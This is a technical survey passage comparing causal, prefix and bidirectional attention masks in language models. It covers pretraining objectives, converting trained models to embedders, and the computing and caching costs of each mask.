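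The mask is constant, so the apparent trade-off between understanding and generation in the first three rows comes from the difference in objectives. The last row suggests that this trade-off is mostly avoidable, because adding long gaps produced a model near the top on both tests.

The mode tokens had a less predictable effect. In a one-shot summarization test on XSum, the token for regular denoising gave the highest ROUGE-1 score, 13.5, compared with 13.2 for no token. The sequential token, which one might expect to suit writing, gave 11.6, and the extreme token gave 8.9. On SuperGLUE, the choice of token made almost no difference.

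Tay and colleagues then trained a 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder on the mixture. After fine-tuning, it set records on most of about 50 tasks, and this time human judges scored some of the tests. On XSum, they gave its summaries 52 points for fluency and 50 overall, while the previous best system got 51 for both. The mixture therefore didn't noticeably damage the model's writing, but the test didn't include a causal LM with the same training.

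### U-PaLM: a short extra stage

Training a new model on several objectives from the beginning takes a lot of computation for a developer who already has a good causal LM. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead produced U-PaLM by training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, already trained on 780 billion tokens, a little longer with a prefix mask. Half of this extra training used the sequential task, a quarter used the regular task and a quarter used the extreme task. It covered 1.3 billion tokens of the original data, took about five days and added 0.16% to the computation.

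| Test | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hard BIG-Bench tasks | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| BBH, with written reasoning | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| MMLU | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| LAMBADA | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 76.9 | 76.4 |

U-PaLM did better on 19 of the 21 BIG-Bench tasks and on 21 of 26 other language tasks. A PaLM checkpoint from halfway through training matched the finished PaLM after the same added stage. The stage also improved fine-tuning results in smaller versions, raising the SuperGLUE score from 83.4 to 86.1 with 8 billion parameters and from 89.5 to 91.4 with 62 billion.

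Tay and Wei's team suggest that two-way reading explains some of the largest gains. In one such task, the model reads a list of moves, such as "Turn right. Take 1 step," and decides whether they lead back to the start. U-PaLM scored 67.0% and PaLM 55.3%. This explanation isn't very convincing, because one can follow the moves well from left to right. The gain was even larger, from 69.1% to 86.1%, on recognizing sarcasm, which the team had classed among the tasks that should benefit least.

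The team changed both the mask and the objectives but did not test them separately. They could have run the same short stage with the mixture under a causal mask, or with ordinary next-token prediction. The second test would also have controlled for the learning rate, which fell to a hundredth of its starting value during the stage. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training often improves a model by itself. In the conversion experiment by Wang and colleagues, a causal LM improved on T0-Eval only when its extra training included denoising, so the objectives probably account for much of the improvement here too.

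One new ability, filling gaps in text, clearly comes from the training objectives. Given a list of instructions with the second step missing, PaLM continued the list without filling the gap, while U-PaLM filled it in correctly. Evidence about longer writing is limited to a few examples. All versions of the model wrote reasonable haiku about a cat baking a cake on a lake, though PaLM's repeated its first line as its last.

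### Code models and the return to a causal mask

The best evidence against these combined designs comes from programming. The team behind *CodeGen2*, at Salesforce, set out to build one prefix LM that could write code, fill gaps in it and classify it. They compared causal and prefix LMs with a billion parameters:

| Test | Causal LM | Prefix LM |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 7.99 | 6.71 |
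| Filling in a single line | 43.37 | 39.11 |
| Filling in several lines | 17.40 | 17.25 |
| Summarizing news (XSum, one-shot) | 10.28 | 9.78 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ, fine-tuned) | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Finding defects in code (fine-tuned) | 63.5 | 64.0 |

The causal LM is ahead on all four generation tests and the prefix LM on both understanding tests, as the trade-off predicts, but most of the gaps are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two models differ by about two of them. The prefix LM was behind throughout training, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the mask may still not be responsible. The visible prefix covered up to 90% of a training sequence, so the prefix objective computed a loss on little more than half of the tokens. Python, the language of HumanEval, made up only 9.4% of the training data. When the team trained on Python alone,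 the prefix LM caught up with the causal LM, and they suspect that the later model had too few supervised tokens of Python.

The UL2 mixture did much worse than the plain prefix LM. On HumanEval, a model trained on it scored nine points lower than the causal baseline. The team blamed the small share of undamaged text. Only one task in seven was sequential, and that task used three quarters of the sequence as the prefix on average. Raising the sequential share to half and shortening the prefix to half of the sequence consistently improved the score, so the training objectives seem to account for most of the nine points. The mixture suited summaries and short answers but not program completion, so a mixture that works for one set of tasks may not work for another.

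The prefix LM's gains on understanding did not persuade the CodeGen2 team to adopt it, because much smaller encoder-only models still beat it. They concluded that the prefix design had no measurable benefit on their tasks and gave the final models a causal mask. They kept two training objectives, with half of the training on ordinary next-token prediction and half on span corruption within single files.

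A causal LM can learn to fill gaps by ordinary next-token prediction if the training text gives the beginning and end of a program first and the missing middle last. Bavarian and colleagues claimed in 2022 that models can learn this without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right generation, but the CodeGen2 team measured a loss of about one point on HumanEval. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) still lists the method alongside next-token prediction as a pretraining task for code models, with the end placed before the beginning in half of the examples.

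## Changing the mask of a model already trained

Most of the strong models with public weights are causal LMs, so a developer who wants a model with bidirectional attention over its input would rather convert one than pretrain a new one. Earlier results are mixed on whether this works. Removing the causal mask over the input during fine-tuning helped the causal LMs of Zhang and colleagues, made no difference on T0-Eval for Wang and colleagues, and lowered the scores of Artetxe and colleagues' models by about eight to ten points.

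### Why a model can fail without its mask

Letting the tokens in a trained causal model attend to later ones doesn't change the model's weights. During causal training, the mask cancels each token's attention scores for later tokens, so training never corrects those scores. They aren't random, because the model computes them with the same query and key matrices it uses for all pairs of positions, but training shaped those matrices only for attending to the current and earlier tokens.

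The untrained scores can easily outweigh the trained ones. Suppose the second token of a ten-token text has scores of 2 and 1 for the two positions the mask let it attend to, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without the mask, eight more tokens enter the softmax. If each scores 1, the eight take 68% of the weight, and the original two weights fall to 0.23 and 0.09. The next layer then receives a vector unlike any it received in training. The last token is affected too, even though it could always attend to the whole text, because from the second layer on it averages over altered vectors.

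In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on multiple-choice questions with a causal mask, then tested them with the mask opened over the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 0.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 79.0% to 5.5% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, where guessing is right about half the time, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The opposite switch did less harm, presumably because the models had already been pretrained at length with a causal mask. Models fine-tuned with the open mask scored 68.6% and 82.3% when tested with it, and 35.1% and 64.4% when tested with the causal one.

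### LLM2Vec: removing the mask and repairing the model

A text embedder doesn't have to write, so it can give up the causal mask entirely. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, convert a causal LM into an embedder in three steps:

1. They remove the mask, so that every token can attend to every other.
2. They train the model to fill gaps. An underscore replaces some of the tokens (20% for most models), and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. It makes each prediction at the position before the gap, because a causal LM has learned to predict the next token there. In "Maria _ the house", the vector at "Maria" has to produce "sold", and it can now use "house" to do so.
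3. They train the model to tell sentences apart, which is called contrastive learning. The model processes each sentence twice, with different random parts of the network switched off. Training pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away.

Steps 2 and 3 each take 1,000 updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, step 2 takes about 100 minutes and step 3 about three hours. Both steps train only small matrices added to the model, a technique called LoRA. BehnamGhader and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen before, so that the training would teach them to attend to later tokens without teaching them new facts.

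They also tried the steps separately. The table gives average scores on 15 tasks from the MTEB embedding benchmark, using the best way of combining the token vectors in each case.

| Treatment | Sheared LLaMA, 1.3B | Llama 2, 7B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, no training | 34.99 | 47.85 | 44.01 |
| Mask removed, no training | 30.26 | 38.22 | 50.07 |
| Mask removed, gap filling | 42.10 | 48.00 | 53.89 |
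| Causal mask, contrastive training | 47.13 | 53.55 | 53.95 |
| Mask removed, contrastive training | 44.83 | 44.13 | 60.29 |
| Mask removed, both kinds of training | 52.40 | 58.97 | 60.50 |

Contrastive training alone did not make up for removing the causal mask from the two Llama models, which scored below causal versions with the same training, by more than nine points for Llama 2. When they were first trained to fill gaps, they scored more than five points above the causal versions. The full method included 1,000 updates that the causal versions did not get, but that is very little training, so most of the gain probably comes from two-way attention.

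Gap filling also improved the vectors of individual words. On chunking, where a simple classifier groups words into phrases, Llama 2 scored 88.23 with its causal mask, 78.24 without it and 91.61 after gap filling. Contrastive training then lowered the score to 89.66, since it shapes the vector for the whole sentence.

Unlike the other models, Mistral improved as soon as the causal mask was removed. When BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask, Mistral's vectors hardly changed, while those of the Llama models changed a great deal. They suspect that Mistral's pretraining included some kind of prefix mask. This is still a guess, but it would fit the results of Artetxe and colleagues, whose prefix LM also worked with either mask.

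With labeled training data, the benefit is much smaller. After BehnamGhader and colleagues trained their embedders on a public collection of 1.5 million examples, the converted models led the causal ones by only 1.1 to 1.6 points on the full benchmark. Even this may overstate the effect of the mask, because their causal models averaged the vectors of all tokens, including early ones that contain nothing from later text. With Mistral, the causal model scored 63.20 and the converted model 64.80. But E5, another embedder built on a version of Mistral, keeps the causal mask and uses only the last token's vector, and it scored 64.56 when trained on public data. The choice of vector seems to account for most of the gap.

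### Causal2Vec: keeping the mask

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Causal2Vec*, trained embedders from several base models on the same public collection, with and without the causal mask. Removing the mask lowered the average score for most of them, and Mistral was again the exception. This is consistent with LLM2Vec, because Lin and colleagues describe only contrastive training after the change, and BehnamGhader and colleagues found the same pattern when they omitted the gap-filling stage. The newer result also shows that labeled data doesn't remove the need for a repair.

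Lin and colleagues therefore keep the mask and put information about the whole text at its beginning. A small encoder with 110 million parameters compresses the text into a single vector, which a learned layer converts into an extra token in front of the text. In "bank of the river", the token for "bank" still can't attend to "river", but it can attend to a summary of the phrase. To form the embedding, they concatenate the final vectors of the extra token and the last token.

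With Mistral as the base, this method scored 66.10 on the full benchmark, against 64.80 for LLM2Vec. It also led by about 0.8 points with each of the two Llama models. Because the small encoder is a trained embedder, the gain might come from the encoder alone. Lin and colleagues tested this on 30 of the datasets, where ordinary causal Mistral scored 64.84. Joining the encoder's output to Mistral's raised the score to 65.02, and the full method raised it to 65.85, so most of the gain requires the language model to process the summary. With the extra token in place, also removing the causal mask lowered the scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

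*LLM2IR* (Yang, 2026) also beat LLM2Vec without changing the mask. It trained causal LMs for document search by treating two random slices of one document as a matching pair. Its training data also differed from LLM2Vec's, so the result is weak evidence about masks, but it suggests that better contrastive examples can help more than bidirectional attention.

### Opening the mask gradually

In *How Do Decoder-Only LLMs Perceive Users?*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues at Ant Group (2026) tested whether changing the mask gradually does less harm. They trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to turn 90 days of an Alipay user's payments, searches and app use into one vector. A simple classifier then uses this vector to predict facts about the user, such as whether they will log in.

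Their mask contains log w in the cells for later tokens. Adding log w to a score multiplies that token's weight by w before the softmax normalizes the row, so w = 0 gives the causal mask and w = 1 gives full visibility. In an initial phase, w depends on how strongly the training loss responds to the token, and it then rises linearly to 1. Yuan and colleagues compared this schedule with a simpler one, which opens the mask step by step without the initial phase, and with several fixed masks. Each score is the AUC averaged over nine tasks, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

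| Mask during training | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Causal | 0.7709 |
| Partly open, three versions | 0.7706 to 0.7718 |
| Fully visible from the start | 0.7721 |
| Opened step by step | 0.7733 |
| Opened step by step after the initial phase | 0.7745 |

The methods rank as expected if opening the mask gradually helps, but their AUCs differ by at most 0.0039, while training itself raised the AUC from 0.6542 to above 0.77. Yuan and colleagues report one score per method, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of these gaps. Their own method beat the causal mask on eight of the nine tasks, while full visibility from the start beat it on only five.

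The differences are probably this small for two reasons. The user's vector comes from a special token at the end of the record, which can attend to everything under any mask, and the models trained on about 143 million examples, enough to recover from an abrupt change. The method also starts less gently than described. In the published formula, w is the sigmoid of a gradient's length. A length can't be negative, so w is at least 0.5, and the mask at least half open, from the first update.

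### Opening the prompt of a model that still has to write

A chatbot must keep causal attention over its answers, so Katz and colleagues change the mask only over the text that the model receives. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, forms one block, and the user's message forms another. Each token in these blocks can attend to its whole block and to everything before that block, while attention over the answer remains causal. The system prompt still can't attend to the user's message, so the chatbot can store the system prompt's vectors and reuse them for every user.

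They used LoRA to fine-tune seven base models on 170,000 examples from eight multiple-choice datasets, mostly about everyday reasoning and school science. They trained each model once with the causal mask and once with the open one, at learning rates chosen to suit the causal version.

| Model | Causal (%) | Open prompt (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 63.3 | 68.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 79.0 | 82.3 | 3.3 |
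| Qwen2.5, 3B | 78.1 | 84.1 | 6.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.6 | 88.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 84.0 | 85.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1 | 85.2 | 1.1 |

All seven models improved, but the largest gain, six points for the smaller Qwen model, came partly from an unusually low causal score on one dataset, HellaSwag. That dataset accounts for half of the gain, with the causal version scoring 66.7% and the open version 90.7%. When Katz and colleagues trained more of the network's matrices, the causal version reached 91.8% on HellaSwag, and its average was only 0.9 points below the open version's. The gains of the two smallest Llama models also shrank in that setup, to about two points each.

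The open prompt helped most consistently on questions that require the model to connect parts of the input. On the harder set of ARC science questions, every model gained between 1.7 and 6.2 points. On WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to, the gains were between 0.7 and 6.4 points. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the right continuation of a short story, four of the seven models did worse. HellaSwag has the longest prompts. Katz and colleagues had truncated long prompts during fine-tuning, and they suspect the models were trained too little with the open mask at that length.

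Most of what the models had to learn was in the attention layers. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training only the query and value matrices gave the best result, 82.3%, and training the query matrix alone still gave 80.3%. When Katz and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the open mask no longer beat the causal one, as one would expect if the weights lack a way to choose among later tokens. After fine-tuning, one attention head in the 1-billion-parameter model attended almost entirely to the next token, which a causal mask blocks.

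These questions are all multiple-choice. Katz and colleagues did not test whether the converted models still write long texts as well as before, so their results provide little evidence about premise 3.

### Native and converted models trained on the same data

Converted models can beat their causal originals and still be worse than models trained with the right mask from the beginning. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, made this comparison with Ettin, a family of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder, trained by masked language modeling with full visibility, and a causal LM, trained by next-token prediction. Both have the same layers and the same training data of up to 2 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model with the other model's mask and a matching objective, using 50 billion more tokens for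 most models and about a third of that for the 1-billion-parameter ones.

The effect of the extra training depended on the task:

- **Inference (MNLI):** with 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3 and the causal LM 88.2. Conversion left the causal LM at about the same level. Even the encoder with 150 million parameters did better, at 89.2.
- **Search (MS MARCO):** the encoder scored 42.2 and the causal LM 39.9. Conversion raised the causal LM to 41.4, closing about two thirds of the gap.
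- **Generative tests:** the causal LM averaged 53.1 and the converted encoder 49.1. The two were about level with 68 million parameters, but the gap exceeded six points with 1 billion.

The shorter conversion of the largest models may exaggerate that last gap, but it was already four points at 400 million parameters. The "generative" average also includes tests in which the model only picks an answer. Weller and colleagues made the unconverted encoder produce text by repeatedly filling in a masked token at the end, and it beat the causal LM on the ARC science questions by 35.6 to 33.6. Among the largest models, the converted encoder led on MMLU by 37.0 to 27.0 but trailed on GSM8K math problems by 18.9 to 32.0.

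This is close to the supposed trade-off between understanding and generation, but the models in each pair differ in both mask and objective, so the comparison can't show that the mask causes it.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran a similar experiment and came to the opposite conclusion about conversion. They took a 610-million-parameter causal LM trained on 100 billion tokens and gave it 22,000 further steps (about 52 billion tokens) of masked language modeling with full visibility. A model pretrained by masked language modeling got the same extra training. After fine-tuning, the converted model was clearly better at classification, including MNLI, and about equal on question answering and search. It also kept the causal LM's lead at labeling individual words. With 12,000 extra steps instead of 22,000, the two models were roughly level.

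They also divided a fixed training budget between the two objectives. Training on next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked language modeling for the rest gave better results than masked language modeling alone. Even with three quarters of the budget on next-token prediction, the results were comparable.

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short pretraining in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, since models learn faster at first with next-token prediction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used much more conversion relative to pretraining, adding about 50% to the pretraining tokens, compared with 2.5% in Ettin. They hid 40% of the tokens during conversion, compared with 15% in Ettin, so their converted model was trained to predict about 21 billion hidden tokens with full visibility, against 7.5 billion. Neither study tested whether a causal LM pretrained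 on trillions of tokens would catch up after a few hundred billion tokens of conversion.

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* describes a conversion with much more training. Zhang and Moiseev's team copied the weights of a Gemma 2 model into both an encoder and a decoder, and removed the mask in the encoder only. When the stacks had the same size, the new attention step between them started from the self-attention weights. The team then trained the whole model on up to 2 trillion tokens. On average, the converted models caught up with the originals after only tens of billions of tokens, but individual tasks moved in different directions. These scores are from before instruction tuning:

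| Test | Original, 2B | Converted, 2B per stack | Original, 9B | Converted, 9B per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 23.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 51.9 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 53.3 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 19.5 | 27.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.9 | 46.8 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC, harder set (science) | 55.5 | 52.0 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
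| TriviaQA (knowledge) | 60.1 | 51.2 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Average of 17 tests | 49.3 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 66.3 |

The smaller model lost mainly on tests of stored knowledge, and most of those losses nearly disappeared in the larger one. The doubled parameters and further training probably explain part of the gains on math. But on the team's own broader average, conversion added only 1.8 points to the smaller model's score. Opening the encoder's mask so that it could read in both directions contributed 4.1 points, so without that change the conversion would apparently have made the model worse.

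The objective used for conversion also affected the scores. With the UL2 mixture, the smaller model scored 90.5 on SuperGLUE after instruction tuning and 42.4 on the prompted tests. With the prefix objective, it scored 88.3 and 46.4. Both versions had the same masks, so this small trade-off comes from the training. Training with the prefix objective also included imitating a larger model's predictions.

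Conversion was also at least as good as training from scratch, except in very small models. Before instruction tuning, the converted models scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher than the same team's encoder-decoders trained from scratch at the three larger sizes, up to 2 billion parameters per stack, and 1.2 points lower at the two smallest.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of retraining explains the most extreme results. Without retraining, the Llama models failed or lost many points. After a thousand updates of training on gap filling, removing the mask was worthwhile for embeddings, and after tens of billions of tokens, a converted model could match its original on a broad set of tests. Matching a model that had full visibility from the start seems to take more retraining, at least on classification.

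But the number of examples isn't decisive. Katz and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on roughly half a million examples, counting repeats, and so did Lin and colleagues, but they mostly got opposite results. Katz and colleagues made 63,000 updates on small batches and tested on new questions from the datasets they had trained on. Lin and colleagues made 1,000 updates on large batches and tested mostly on kinds of task absent from the training data. A model may learn to use later tokens for a familiar kind of question long before it can do so in general. This could also be why Wang and colleagues found no benefit on T0-Eval, where the tasks were unfamiliar.

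How much a model gains from changing the mask also depends on the task. Labeling words and averaging all token vectors both rely directly on the early positions, which the causal mask affects most. When the result comes from the last token, as in E5 and the Alipay models, the mask makes little difference after enough training. Changing the mask also helps little on tests of stored knowledge.

The base model also matters, and published successes may overstate the benefit of removing the mask. Lin and colleagues point out that most embedders with the mask removed are built on Mistral, the only model in these experiments that improved without any repair.

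## Computing costs and where each mask is used

Models with a visible prefix did better in several experiments, but most developers still choose a causal mask, probably partly because it requires less computation. A causal mask lets software skip almost half of the attention calculations for a long input, and it lets a chatbot reuse its stored results when a conversation continues.

### Processing an input once

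Under a causal mask, the first token of a 1,000-token input attends to one position, the second to two, and so on, for a total of 500,500 pairs. With full visibility, every token attends to all 1,000 positions, for a total of 1,000,000 pairs. Simple code computes scores for all 1,000,000 pairs in either case and then adds the mask, so the two designs require the same amount of computation, as in the calculation by Raffel and colleagues.

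FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, divides the table of pairs into square tiles. Hailey Schoelkopf explains in the blog post *Prefix Linear Attention Can Outspeed Causal Linear Attention* that the program can skip any tile the mask blocks completely, which makes causal attention up to twice as fast. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 positions has 100 tiles of 100 by 100. The causal mask blocks 45 of them completely, and the program computes the other 55. It can't skip single cells, so it computes all of the ten tiles on the diagonal, even though the mask blocks about half of each.

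These pairs are only part of the work, because every token also passes through matrices that require the same arithmetic per token whatever the length of the text. In a standard layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers, full attention over 1,000 tokens takes about 4% as much arithmetic as everything else, so a prefix mask adds about 2% to the total for a causal mask. For 100,000 tokens, the prefix mask makes the total about 1.7 times as large.

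The comparison reverses for linear attention, the softmax-free kind in the proof by Ding and colleagues. Without the softmax, a layer can add up the products of all keys and values in one matrix and multiply each query by it. The layer computes this matrix only once if every position can see the whole text, but under a causal mask each position needs its own partial sum, and efficient code has to work through the text in chunks. A prefix mask can therefore be faster. Schoelkopf had not yet written a program to measure the gain, and many newer kinds of linear attention, which gradually reduce the weight of older text, may not benefit.

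### Adding a turn to a conversation

Most of the extra computation comes when the input grows. The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Under a causal mask, each token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it, so the cache stays valid when text is added.

Suppose a user sends a message of 1,000 tokens, the model answers with 200, and the user replies with 100. A causal model keeps the stored keys and values for the first 1,200 tokens and processes only the 100 new ones. If a prefix LM treats the whole history as its prefix, tokens in the first message can now attend to the user's reply, which changes their vectors. The stored keys and values in the first layer are still correct, because they depend only on each token and its position. Those in every later layer are wrong, so the model has to process all 1,300 tokens.

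Treating each message as a closed block can avoid this. Tokens in a block attend to each other in both directions but not to later text, like those in the system prompt in the experiments by Katz and colleagues.

| Mask | Tokens processed for the reply | Attention pairs | Can the first message attend to the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 100 | 125,050 | No |
| Prefix, whole history | 1,300 | 1,690,000 | Yes |
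| Each message a closed block | 100 | 130,000 | No |

Closed blocks require little more computation than a causal mask, but they don't allow two-way attention between turns. If the user first asks "Is there a bank nearby?" and then adds "I mean of the river," the correction cannot change the vector at "bank." If the first message is a contract and the second is a question about it, the model processes the contract without the question, as a causal model would.

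In *Intermittent Semi-Working Mask*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three causal models on about 27,000 conversations, once with the causal mask and once with the closed-block mask. On MT-Eval, a test of multi-turn conversation, the block mask raised the average score from 5.87 to 6.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.32 to 6.40 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 6.84 to 7.00 for Qwen2.5 14B. It also raised Llama's accuracy on competition math problems from 15.7% to 18.0%. They did not train a model with a full prefix mask, so these results don't measure how much accuracy closed blocks lose compared with one.

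Hu and colleagues also argue that their mask keeps the advantage that Ding and colleagues proved for the prefix mask, because the last message can attend to every example in the conversation. This seems right only if all the examples are in one message. If two contradictory examples were in separate messages, the first still couldn't attend to the second, and the hand-built network would give the causal answer.

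The savings are easier to confirm. In simulated conversations of 20 turns, with 40-token messages and 160-token answers, the block mask was only about 0.5 to 1 millisecond slower than the causal one. With a full prefix mask, the model would have to process 38,800 input tokens over such a conversation instead of 800. In training, a causal model can learn from all 20 answers in one pass over 4,000 tokens, but under a full prefix mask each answer has a different prefix, so the conversation becomes 20 training texts totaling 42,000 tokens.

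None of this matters when a model reads one input, answers and stops, as in translation or classification. A prefix LM can still use its cache while it generates the answer, and the only extra computation is for the additional attention pairs.

### Sharing a prompt between users

Many requests to a chatbot start with the same text, such as the developer's system prompt. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how serving software stores the keys and values of a shared beginning and reuses them for later requests, a method called prefix caching. "Prefix" here means only the common start of several prompts. The method normally relies on a causal mask. Turns in a conversation also share a beginning, because the model has no memory of its own and each turn is a new request that repeats the whole history.

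If 1,000 users send messages after the same 2,000-token system prompt, a causal model can process that prompt once instead of 1,000 times. With a prefix mask over the entire input, the system prompt's vectors depend on each user's message, so the users can't share them. They can share them if the system prompt is its own block, but a causal cache is more flexible because software can cut it at any token. If two documents are identical for the first 1,500 tokens and then differ, a causal model can reuse the results for those 1,500 tokens. But if each document is a single two-way block, a difference near the end changes the vectors at the beginning.

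Keeping a cache between turns takes memory. GPT-3 needs 4.5 megabytes per token, according to *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention* (2024), so the 1,200 tokens in the example would take 5.4 gigabytes. Newer models need far less. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.1 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens in its 31-billion-parameter model, or about 34 kilobytes per token. A smaller cache is easier to keep between turns, so a mask that can't reuse it is at a greater disadvantage.

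### BLOOM and later language models

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, justify the causal design of their 176-billion-parameter model with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, not with caching. Causal LMs had done best immediately after pretraining, and developers could efficiently convert them to a non-causal design later. Le Scao and colleagues also note that all state-of-the-art language models with over 100 billion parameters were causal, although GLM-130B, which has a prefix mask, appeared in the same year. They generally preferred kinds of model that had scaled well and had good software support.

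The BLOOM team based the decision on zero-shot tests because fine-tuning a model of this size is unwieldy. But they then fine-tuned BLOOM on prompted tasks to make BLOOMZ, and Wang and colleagues had found that some non-causal models did better after this kind of fine-tuning. Schoelkopf, who worked on BLOOMZ, reports that the team tried a prefix mask during the fine-tuning and saw no clear difference, certainly not enough to justify the extra cost and trouble.

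Causal masks remain standard in the language models that researchers build on. Hu and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as causal, and *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* describes Qwen3 the same way. Google DeepMind calls Gemma 4 "decoder-only", which is less informative because the term also covers prefix LMs. Gemma 4's design shows how much the cache matters to its developers. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, some versions share stored results between layers, and others use the same vectors as both keys and values. A small helper network that drafts several tokens ahead also uses the main model's cache, so it doesn't have to process the prompt itself.

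Outsiders mostly have to guess which mask a closed model uses. A June 2026 ranking reproduced by Google DeepMind, based on blind comparisons by human raters, lists the sizes of open-weight models such as GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also lists whether each is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. Both entries are blank for the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though neither would reveal the mask anyway. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt helped commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as one would expect if those models were causal. This evidence is indirect and concerns older versions.

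### Images inside a causal model

Prefix masks are more common in models that process images. An image has no natural reading order, so there is little reason to hide its lower right corner from its upper left. Google's PaliGemma, from 2024, puts the image and the text prompt in one visible prefix. Its image tokens can therefore attend to the prompt, and its developers thought this was why it beat versions that applied a causal mask to the prompt.

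Gemma 3 lacks that benefit. Its attention is bidirectional only for image inputs, according to Google's *Gemma explained*. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, add that each image becomes 256 tokens, which can attend to one another but not to a question that follows. The bidirectional attention adds only 32,640 attention pairs per image, and because the image tokens don't attend to the question, their stored results remain valid however many questions the user asks. PaliGemma would have to process the image again for each new question. This may be why a chat model like Gemma 3 uses the more limited mask, though neither source gives that as the reason.

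Gu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much it matters whether image tokens can attend to the question. They trained a small component to delete most of the image tokens after the first five layers, both in Gemma 3, where the image tokens can't attend to the question, and in T5Gemma 2, whose encoder lets the image and question attend to each other. When the component deleted 80% of the image tokens in Gemma 3, accuracy on ChartQA was 68.8%, compared with 62.2% for an older method that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention. In T5Gemma 2, the figures were 63.0% and 51.8%. The learned method's lead was larger in T5Gemma 2, but the two models also differ in size and design. The Gemma 3 result shows that a model can learn which parts of an image tend to matter for a task without seeing the particular question.

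Gemma 4's report doesn't specify how image tokens attend to one another inside the language model. Software for running the 12-billion-parameter version suggests it continues the Gemma 3 approach. The documentation for vLLM's *gemma4 unified* mentions helper functions for bidirectional attention, and the third-party package *rlx-gemma 0.2.6* has a setting that limits such attention to "vision". The mask may matter more in this version than in the others because this version has no separate image encoder in which the parts of an image could attend to one another first.

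### A chemistry model that did better without the prefix mask

*Project Ariadne* is a counterexample because the prefix mask hurt performance even though it left the number of supervised tokens unchanged. Morgunov and Batista built a synthesis planner with only 16 million parameters. The prompt names the target molecule and may add the number of steps or a required starting material. Under either mask, the loss covers only the plan. An earlier planner had used an encoder-decoder, so they thought reading the prompt in both directions might help.

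The model works backward from the target, so the first reaction it writes is the last step of the synthesis. The table shows how often its top suggestion matched the reference plan, and how often the correct first reaction appeared among its ten best suggestions.

| Prompt | Top plan correct, causal (%) | Top plan correct, prefix (%) | First reaction found, causal (%) | First reaction found, prefix (%) |
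|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 22.5 | 13.8 | 60.0 | 43.8 |
| Target and number of steps | 26.9 | 18.8 | 66.9 | 50.6 |
| Target and starting material | 18.8 | 7.5 | 55.6 | 28.1 |

The prefix mask did worse than the causal one mainly at finding the first reaction. This is surprising, because choosing that reaction depends most directly on reading the prompt, which is where a prefix mask should help. When the model did find the first reaction, it found the rest of the plan 64% to 67% of the time with the prefix mask and 67% to 71% with the causal one.

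The format of the data may explain why the prefix mask didn't help. When Morgunov and Batista test the model, they give it the target twice, once in the specification and again at the start of the plan. This works like repeating the prompt and gives a causal model much of the benefit of two-way reading, so the prefix mask has little to add. But that doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far. The test has only 160 target molecules, and the comparison seems to involve one trained model per mask, so I would not generalize from it to language models.

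### Text diffusion and the cache

Caching is harder for diffusion language models. They fill in several words of the answer at each step, so a position can use words to its right that the model has already chosen. If every position can attend to every other, each new word changes the vectors at every position, including those in the prompt. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the model has to process all 4,224 positions at every step. With causal attention, the model can store the prompt's results and process only the 128 answer positions, but a position can no longer use the words to its right.

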